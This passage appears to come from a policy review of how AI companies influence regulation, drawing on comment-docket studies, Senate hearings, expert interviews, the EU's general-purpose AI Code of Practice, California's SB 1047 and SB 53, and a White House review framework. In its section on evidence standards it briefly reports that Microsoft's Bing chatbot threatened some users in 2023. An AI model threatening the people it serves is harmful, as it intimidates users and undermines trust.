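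Tran and colleagues' counts seem more reliable than their labels, because a campaign group can cite fifty sources that all support the same position, and the study did not record which policies a comment supported or how it used each source. It also counted trade associations separately from businesses, though associations usually represent them. Associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of individual firms, so a company that submits a thin comment may be leaving the legal argument to its association.

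Citations are also a poor measure of what a frontier developer can teach a regulator. If OpenAI described in a comment how a model had behaved in unpublished tests, officials would learn something nobody else could tell them, but the comment would score zero for citations. A low count can mean that a company made unsupported claims or that it offered first-hand knowledge, so the study can't separate claims officials would have to take on trust from evidence they could check.

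Many of the AI dockets have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues could not compare the comments in them with a final rule. Research on other federal rules is mixed on whether comments matter. They cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that about two thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did this to make their rules easier to defend in court. A citation of a company's comment is therefore weak evidence that the company influenced the rule.

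### Who testifies, and what everyone assumes

A committee decides who testifies at a hearing, whereas anyone can send a public comment. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people gave about 15 hours of testimony.

Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. Leach then went through the testimony in passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on which beliefs about AI the participants seemed to share. Three came up repeatedly among industry witnesses and senators:

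- AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies are building AI that carries American values, so strict rules would help China.

Each of these beliefs rules out some policies before anyone has debated them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted to pause AI development, but said "I don't think it's going to happen." A senator who believes development is inevitable has no reason to ask what a pause would involve.

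The clearest sign of industry influence is that Blumenthal repeated an industry claim without its caveat. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI might one day help with climate change and cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Other examples are weaker because the senators raised the ideas before the industry witnesses did. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker had used it at the first hearing. Senator Chris Coons also raised the threat of AI built on Chinese Communist Party values at the first hearing, well before a company head warned at the fifth against copying China's approach to regulation. The transcripts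 can't show whether the senators had picked up these ideas from industry earlier or the ideas were already common in Washington.

The witness list was also less one-sided than Leach suggests. Leach writes that industry made up ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight are listed only as technology industry, and five more had a current or past tie to it. Those five did not necessarily speak for the industry. They include William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause. The more striking gap is that no witness is listed simply as a representative of civil society, so the senators heard little from groups that speak for people AI has already harmed. Leach gives the example of older people who lose money to automated scams.

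Leach did the coding alone and didn't count how often each belief came up or how often someone challenged it. The study therefore shows that the three beliefs were present and that some senators held them, but not how dominant they were. At least one of the beliefs has since lost support within the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who testified at the second hearing, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026.

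### Influence that leaves no transcript

Much of the contact between companies and officials happens in private, so researchers have to ask the people who see it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

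Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it worked through an identifiable channel and the resulting policy harms the public interest. A company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule does not meet this definition. Their interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) | What it involves |
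|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or supplying the computing power it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding unfavourable facts and publicising good ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
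| Media capture | 7 | Shaping what the press reports |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

The bottom row fits well with what Tran and colleagues found two years later. Companies don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with technical comments, but most of the experts thought companies had better ways to influence policy. Some of these, such as dinner with a senator's staff, leave no record in a docket. Together, the two studies suggest that industry influence through public comments is unusually easy to see and probably not very strong.

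A former congressional staffer said that companies can use technical detail to set the agenda. They like to argue "in the technical weeds", the staffer said, because they have more data than anyone else and can produce more of it. Officials who accept those terms have already lost much of the argument. A researcher at a British think tank similarly said that turning a political question into a technical one shuts out groups with a stake in the answer. This is a difficulty for governments that need technical advice, because the advice is useful to them but also gives the adviser an advantage.

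Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. When they described what capture would look like, most worried about weak rules or none. Only three discussed the classic scenario, in which big companies seek strict rules that keep out competitors. One of the three dismissed it as irrelevant to an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

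Seventeen interviews can identify ways companies might influence policy, but they can't measure how much influence companies have. The experts also saw a list of channels before naming any, which may have led them to name more, and people who work at advocacy groups may notice industry's lobbying more readily than their own. The interviews took place before any US state had passed a frontier AI law and before companies had much binding regulation to contest.

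Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more critical. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they argue that AI companies' influence threatens the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they analysed news articles published around large global AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are more useful for finding tactics that companies have tried than for judging how often those tactics work, because journalists have more reason to write about a lobbying campaign than about a meeting that led to no change.

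The number of lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, according to a count by the US consumer group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. Industry had hired 85 percent of them. In Brussels, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with industry. Also in 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert said that many elected officials took this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

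These figures cover people and meetings, not money or results. They also come from a year when the main US commitments on AI were voluntary, so they are a poor guide to what companies spend now that three states have frontier AI laws and Congress is considering several more. But they support Olson's prediction that a few companies with a lot at stake will organise more easily than a large public.

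### What five companies ask for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), written for Tech Policy Press, compares the main policy statements of five developers. These include Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, OpenAI's *Public Policy Agenda*, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, an essay by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Microsoft's *Governing AI*, which dates from 2023 and may no longer reflect what the company wants.

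| Company | Government power over releases | Audits and disclosure | State laws | International coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block a release that risks catastrophe | Independent assessors, assigned at random; whistleblower protection; 15 days to report a stolen model | Federal law should override them only if it is at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal | A global standards body; a possible treaty with China to slow AI that improves itself |
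| OpenAI | The US government's existing AI testing centre would become its main testing body; no position on whether it could stop a release | Every state should require audits, a public safety framework and incident reports; whistleblower protection | A bridge to a national standard; states would lead on child safety, energy and education | None listed |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits by established firms, at first on whether a company followed its own process | No clear position on overriding them | None listed |
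| Microsoft | A regulator would license models and the data centres that train them | Outside testing as part of licensing; annual transparency reports | Critical of the current patchwork | None listed |
| Meta | No review before release; officials would get partly trained models and technical staff during training | No mention of outside audits; cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents | None listed | Cooperation between US developers and the US government only |

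The companies disagree most about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Anthropic would give an agency that power, even though it builds some of the most capable models and could be among the first companies blocked. It also has commercial reasons to propose this, since the agency would restrict its competitors too, and customers who care about safety may prefer a company that asks for strict rules. Still, officials can learn more from a company that requests a rule that could block its own products than from one that requests a lenient rule.

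Commercial interest explains Meta's opposition to delay more easily than its offer of partly trained models. Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is held back "even by a month", and a delay would also reduce Meta's sales. The offer, however, would expose trade secrets. It would also help with the problem that Kwon and Casper identified, that officials can't investigate a system they don't know exists. Under Meta's proposal, the government would receive a lot of information but have very little authority to use it.

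OpenAI and Google fall between these two. A stronger federal testing centre that could test models but not block their release would give OpenAI an official evaluation to cite, with little risk of delaying its launches. Google's plan for companies to certify their own models has a similar advantage. Both proposals would still place burdens on the companies. Google, for example, would have to help pay for the new body and submit to annual audits.

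Microsoft sells computing power to other developers, and its blueprint would require cloud companies to know their customers. Complying would be expensive for Microsoft, but much more expensive for a small cloud provider without a large compliance department. Licences for data centres would probably favour the companies that already own most of them.

The audit proposals differ in what an auditor could find. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own process, as Google suggests for the early years, a company with an undemanding process can pass easily. Anthropic proposes assigning assessors at random, which a company wouldn't do if it planned to choose a friendly one.

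Zuckerberg's essay doesn't mention audits, but in September Meta signed the White House accord, which includes a promise of an independent external auditor. A company that leaves a measure out of a policy paper may therefore still agree to it. Press reports of the accord don't mention any power to block a release, which these companies disagree about.

A company that sells across the country would normally prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. Anthropic's position goes against this interest, because it would leave state laws in force until Congress passed a law at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal. OpenAI would let states lead on child safety, where it has a lot to lose as the maker of a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. But it would reserve highly technical review for the federal government, whose testing centre has little money and relies on voluntary agreements.

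International coordination can serve a company's interest even when it slows the company down, because a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic's suggested treaty, modelled on the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear weapons, would reduce that risk by holding Chinese developers to the same limits. Meta cites competition with China as a reason to move quickly.

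These positions are all public, so they may not reflect what the companies want. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company risks little by asking for a new agency until lawmakers are close to creating one. Its lobbyists' private comments on specific clauses of a bill would be much better evidence of what it wants, but they rarely become public.

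### Objections from outside the five

Pielemeier and colleagues note that competitors, advocates and governments have criticised the proposals. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, responded with a post, asking in its title who gets to define the rules for AI. The question is fair because a rule can favour large companies without mentioning size. If an annual audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a company that earned $10 billion and 10 percent at one that earned $50 million. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suspected that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason. They would have little new to pay for, while their competitors would have to catch up.

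Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as rules that apply only above a certain level of spending or computing power already do. The exemption also weakens the objection, because a company that can't afford a $5 million audit is unlikely to be training a frontier model. The objection is strongest for mid-sized companies, which are large enough for the rules to cover but too small to absorb the cost easily.

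Pielemeier and colleagues object that the companies offer many proposals but few clear rules. They want governance that includes more people, protects human rights, and settles who is responsible and who pays when something goes wrong. A company can support tests, audits and a new agency without accepting liability for the harm its model causes. Some advocates argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Leach similarly argues that speculative benefits took attention away from discrimination and environmental damage in the Senate hearings. OpenAI's and Google's proposals cover a broader range of risks, but people who have already lost work or money to AI had no part in writing them.

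*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the worry, missing from most discussions of regulatory capture, that industries other than AI might also try to bend the rules. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies all have reason to fear competition from AI, and they are well organised. A central AI regulator might end up protecting them from a useful product.

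### Whether demanding evidence favours the companies

Participants in this debate disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should have before they act and who should have to produce it, though nobody opposes using evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that many commenters were confused about what "evidence-based policy" could mean when developers hold so much of the evidence.

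*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of people asking for a high standard of proof. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. In an article that year, seventeen researchers wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks behind them should meet a high standard.

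Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without ever publishing a full account of what had caused it. Some harms, such as subtle bias, are also harder to measure than others. A disaster that has never happened leaves no data at all, and a long run of successes can make engineers careless, as it did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The industry also pays for much of the research. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to companies that the article didn't disclose, including a vice president at Meta. (The article later added a general note that some affiliations were missing.)

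They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades stressing scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it can't show that a particular request for evidence is insincere. Tobacco companies disputed harms that had already killed many people, while some of the most serious AI risks are still forecasts.

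A better argument is that a high standard of proof favours whoever holds the evidence, even if that company never lobbied for it. If officials impose nothing on a developer until somebody proves that its model is dangerous, a developer with a worrying test result can avoid requirements by staying quiet. In Milgrom's model of disclosure, companies reveal their results because the regulator assumes the worst about a company that doesn't. A high standard of proof makes the regulator assume the best, which removes the pressure to disclose.

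Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rules. *Substantive* rules limit what a developer may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* rules govern how a developer works and what it must record, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting requirement sooner, since the reports would supply the missing evidence.

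One paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, internal and external risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By its count, the United States had fully adopted only one by February 2025, a government AI institute. State laws have since added several others.

Written records matter especially because companies have reasons not to keep them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe a danger in an email, since an opposing lawyer might later show it to a jury. If companies had a duty to document risks, they could no longer avoid writing them down. They might also be more careful, because a court could compare one company's records with another's.

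The two camps are closer than the argument makes them seem. As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, the seventeen researchers also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting. But the researchers didn't say what regulators should do to bring these about.

Some critics raise a more fundamental objection, doubting that lawmakers should write special rules for AI at all. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies, from the printing press to video games, have repeatedly caused wonder, then fear, then bad laws. Early rules can lock in the first designs, discourage experiments and protect companies that are already large. Legislators also have to guess how a technology will develop, and agencies later find revising a rule so slow and legally risky that they often don't try. Dickinson would leave most problems to general law, such as the rules on fraud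 and compensation for harm, which judges can apply as new cases arise. The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the same worry about acting too early.

One clear advantage of general law over a detailed AI statute is that it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the next model. But courts usually learn what a company knew only after someone is harmed and sues. That may be soon enough when a chatbot libels a politician, but it would be too late if a model helped someone release a pathogen, and no award of damages would be large enough to compensate for the harm.

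Supporters and opponents of regulation both also cite regulatory capture. Dickinson expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape any law meant to constrain them, so fewer laws would mean fewer chances for capture. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed expected capture to produce weak rules or no rules, so a decision to regulate less could itself result from capture. Researchers could study which kind of capture is more common in AI policy by comparing early drafts of bills with final texts and with what each company asked for.

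Dickinson's warning about lock-in applies most clearly to substantive rules, but process rules can also go out of date. Casper and colleagues defend requirements that start above a certain amount of training computation or cost, on the grounds that the worst result of a badly placed threshold is some unnecessary paperwork. This accounts only for companies covered by mistake. A threshold can also miss a dangerous model, and officials who receive no report on that model may assume there is nothing to report. Lawmakers could let an agency adjust the threshold, but that would depend on the agency continuing to revise its rules, which Dickinson thinks agencies do badly.

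## Case studies of rules written with many participants

Counting comments and interviewing experts can show who has access to officials, but these methods rarely show what became of a particular demand. Case studies are better for this because a reader can follow one clause from draft to draft. Three recent sets of rules for frontier AI involved outsiders to very different degrees. The EU invited about a thousand people to help with a code of practice. California asked a group of academics for advice, then asked the public to comment on it. The White House showed its framework to selected companies and later refused to hand over key documents about it.

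### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, roughly dangers serious enough to affect public health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs and follows the Code has less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves its compliance another way.

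The AI Office opened the process with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The European Commission (2024) counted nearly 1,000 attendees, including model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups and academics. Thirteen independent experts wrote the drafts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office chose them partly for their expertise and lack of financial interests. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

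| Text | Published | Time for comments | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | Two weeks | 22 measures, with performance indicators to follow |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Until 15 January | 21 commitments, with provisional performance indicators |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Until the end of March | 18 commitments and no performance indicators |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | 12 commitments in three chapters |

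The schedule was tight for everyone. Participants sent 354 responses to the first draft, and the chairs had about three weeks to read them and write the second. The chairs admitted in that draft that they had concentrated on clarifying and adding detail, and that some passages might be unchanged only because they hadn't got to them yet.

The loss of the performance indicators matters more than the shrinking number of commitments, which doesn't prove that the Code got weaker, since drafters can merge two duties into one. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had promised specific indicators that would be hard to get around. They would have given the AI Office a fixed standard to measure companies against. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them, tightened the reporting duties instead, and said participants should not expect indicators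 in the final version either.

### Separate access for model providers

The chairs held workshops that only companies developing general-purpose models could attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, found that 15 of the invitees on the reported list, nearly half, were US companies. The investigation drew on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers.

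About 350 other organisations were limited to the working groups and large plenary meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat, though they could react with emojis. The deadline to request a speaking slot sometimes passed before the document under discussion was available. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up to find possible allies.

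Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19, officials at the workshop told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Both campaign groups exist to oppose corporate influence, so they had reason to look for it. But no one disputes that the provider workshops took place, since the chairs listed them in the second draft as a feature of the process. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true of the plenary but not of the workshops.

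There is a reasonable case for the workshops, since only a developer can say whether a proposed test is practical, and it won't describe its unreleased models in front of a thousand people. However, the other participants could not answer what the companies said there. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In Krishna and Morgan's model of biased experts, a second adviser is most valuable when there is a chance for rebuttal. The AI Office could have allowed some rebuttal by circulating a summary with the trade secrets removed.

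The AI Office also hired consultants to help run the process. In *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, Kroet (2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking a complaint about these consultants to the European Ombudsman. The lead firm, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft in 2024, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the paying members of CEPS, a think tank in the consortium. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaign groups consulted, said such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. People who summarise comments can influence a text without drafting any of it, but the investigation gives no example of a slanted summary.

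### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The Code's list of systemic risks was among its most contested parts, because it determines what every provider of an advanced model has to test for. One entry was large-scale illegal discrimination. For example, thousands of employers might screen job applicants with tools built on the same model, and that model might score women lower.

Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice* shows that the code's first draft listed discrimination alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The second draft kept discrimination on this mandatory list but added a second list of risks that providers could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft then asked the drafters to move discrimination to the optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained both companies' papers and found that the request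 was worded identically in each.

Under the third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice, a provider now had to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected within days. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the AI Act's own definition of systemic risk covers fundamental rights, and that the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), added that the draft departed from the first international scientific report on AI safety, which did treat threats to fundamental rights as a risk of these models. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also protested.

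The final Code is a compromise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A provider that finds no systemic risk from discrimination need not do anything more about it, so whether discrimination is addressed depends largely on how thoroughly the provider looks for it.

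The lobbying papers are good evidence of what Google and Microsoft wanted, but weaker evidence that the companies caused the change. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters had their own reason, which was that a company that builds a hiring tool knows more about its use than the developer of the underlying model. That is true, but the harm from manipulation also depends on how people use a model, and manipulation stayed on the mandatory list. The wider duty in the final text suggests the protests had some effect too.

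### Who signed the Code

The main companies had leverage because a voluntary code is worth little if they reject it. They had no formal veto, since the Commission could approve the text without them. But one civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign".

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a similar complaint in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a nonprofit. They wrote that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest text in the final weeks, and that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by signatures. They thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because it could make the Code the official standard for compliance whether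 or not the companies signed.

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's page now lists 21 that have accepted the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called some of the Code's other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" (The Star, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta signed none of the Code, and the list has no Chinese developers.

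Nemitz and Oueslati say Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the company threatened not to sign unless the text changed significantly. The third draft, a month later, made concessions. It removed the performance indicators, softened the copyright duties and made discrimination an optional risk to assess, but Meta still refused to sign. The AI Act still applies to both Meta and xAI.

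Hardly anyone praised the final code. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups largely found it too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. Criticism from both sides does not necessarily mean the code was balanced, because it would also be likely if one side had won most of the arguments and still wanted more.

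### What keeps civil society groups out

Civil society groups had similar trouble before work on the Code began. For *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), four students at the Geneva Graduate Institute interviewed people from groups that had followed the negotiations over the AI Act itself and over a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has more member countries.

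| Kind of barrier | What the groups described |
|---|---|
| Financial | Too little money for travel, staff and the legal help needed to draft amendments; few grants for advocacy |
| Technical | Experts too expensive to employ full-time; dependence on academics with limited time; hard-to-enter standards bodies |
| Procedural | Closed drafting meetings, short deadlines, missing minutes, late changes to agreed texts |

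Some barriers reinforce each other. A group with two employees can't attend every meeting, so it depends on minutes. If there are none, it misses the period when an amendment might have succeeded. Online meetings save the cost of travel, but several interviewees said that much of the useful discussion happens informally in person. Large technology companies have offices in Brussels, while groups from poorer countries sometimes can't get visas.

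In the first phase of the Council of Europe talks, civil society groups took part alongside governments and others. When a new committee took over to draft the treaty, most of the work moved to closed meetings, and the groups heard about decisions afterwards in plenary sessions. Their technical knowledge and budgets hadn't suddenly changed, so the change in procedure is the most likely reason they lost influence.

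The AI Act negotiations ended similarly. One interviewee's coalition had persuaded the European Parliament to back a ban on biometric mass surveillance, but the Parliament, the Commission and the member states settled the final text in private in December 2023 and left out the coalition's position. Civil society did have access to the Commission's consultation on the proposed law, to which 160 organisations, including trade unions and consumer groups, had responded.

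Ki and colleagues conclude that poor institutions explain the groups' weak position at least as well as a lack of technical expertise does. The evidence is thin, since they interviewed only six of the 17 groups they contacted and spoke to no officials or companies. One of the six was fairly content with the process and said, "If it's not broken, don't fix it." But the later complaints about the Code describe the same closed meetings and short deadlines, which makes the finding more believable. Procedural barriers are also the cheapest to remove, since publishing minutes costs far less than paying for a technical expert at every group.

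### California after the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in February 2024 with the support of several advocacy groups. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down, and a yearly independent audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

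Wiener weakened the bill that summer to win support. He dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue a company before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for both changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He asked for more empirical evidence and argued that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how dangerous their use would be, and that smaller models could be just as harmful.

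Newsom asked for a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* names 24 outside reviewers of its draft, mostly academics, and lists none as affiliated with an AI company. The group published the draft in March 2025 with a feedback form that anyone could fill in.

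The draft received just over 60 responses. Academia, business and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them, so no sector dominated by numbers. Some respondents said AI companies were more cooperative than the tobacco and oil companies that the draft had cited as warnings. Others doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI. Respondents disagreed about using computing power to decide which models a law should cover, though everyone who raised the subject accepted that the measure has serious flaws.

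The final report, in June, was more critical of relying on computing power alone. It also gave more space to models used only inside companies, whistleblowers who aren't employees, and the risk that courts would strike down disclosure rules on free speech grounds. The group attributed these changes to a combination of the comments, its own further review and new developments. It kept the comments anonymous unless their writers published them, so outsiders can't tell which sector got what it wanted.

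Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 as a narrow bill on whistleblowers and public computing power. The report took no position on any bill, but in July he added transparency rules based on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Demand | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | Dropped |
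| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Dropped |
| Yearly independent audits | From 2026 | Dropped |
| Checks on customers by cloud companies | Yes | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on serious risks |
| Public computing cluster for researchers | Planned | Planned |
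| Largest fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, if the violation caused or threatened serious harm | $1 million |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's process rules, in Casper and colleagues' terms, but dropped the substantive ones. SB 1047 would have let the state penalise a company for releasing a model that was too dangerous. A company usually complies with SB 53 if it publishes an honest plan and follows it, even if the plan is poor. The fines are also much lower. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $20 million under SB 1047 and is $1 million under SB 53.

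The removal of audits from SB 53 is harder to explain. The working group favoured third-party assessment, and bills under discussion in New York and Illinois at the time included yearly audits. Wiener's July version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but the final version didn't. Some commenters had warned the working group that the field lacked standards and that auditors struggled to get access to models, which is a fair reason to wait. Winshell blames industry lobbying for the loss of safety and liability provisions, and both explanations could be true.

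Lawmakers also ignored some of the advice. The working group cautioned against using company size to decide which developers to cover, because small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. SB 53 nevertheless reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models also exceed a computing power threshold. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, but a year later he signed SB 53, which does the same. The difference in strictness between the two bills therefore seems to explain his change of mind better than the reason he gave.

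SB 53 gained much wider acceptance than the earlier bill. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that signed the EU's Code, or a safety agreement with the federal government, as meeting the state's requirements. Some industry associations still opposed the bill.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

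New York went further in places, setting the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports as SB 1047 and creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. Ziosi and co-authors credit SB 53 with inspiring both New York's framework and the one Illinois adopted in July 2026.

Similar laws are easier for companies to follow, and a state that stays close to an existing law can expect less opposition. But states also copy the weaknesses, as New York did with California's undefined terms on internal use. A compromise that Wiener made to get the California governor's signature has become the starting point for lawmakers in other states who had no part in negotiating it.

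### The White House framework

The third case is the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. President Trump ordered the framework in June 2026, and the administration finished it by its internal deadline of 1 August. A week later, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of the details were confidential.

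Officials previewed the framework to selected technology companies in August. Drawing on reporting by Semafor, Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials generally left out smaller companies and those that release their models openly. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from more than 25 organisations on the left and the right asking the White House to publish the text.

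The Protect Democracy Project's lawsuit got no further. The Information reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, sent the letter in which the administration refused to produce key documents.

The argument for secrecy is largely the same as the argument for classifying the government's hacking tests. Developers could train their models to pass a published test, and hostile governments could look for attacks it misses. Companies may also be more willing to tell officials about an unfixed flaw if they trust that the document describing it will stay private.

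These are good reasons to withhold tests, thresholds and results, but much weaker reasons to withhold the rest of the procedure, such as how long a review takes, who makes the decision, and whether a company can challenge it. Drug regulators publish their procedures while keeping many of the companies' trade secrets confidential. An attacker gains little from knowing that a review lasts 30 days instead of 60, but a small developer planning a launch would find that very useful.

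The coalition complains that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. A company that has seen the framework can run the right tests during training and schedule its release around the review. A competitor that learns the requirements later may have to repeat months of work. Developers that publish their model files have more to lose from learning of a requirement late, because they can't recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Developers are also less free to skip a voluntary review if banks or government departments come to expect reviewed models.

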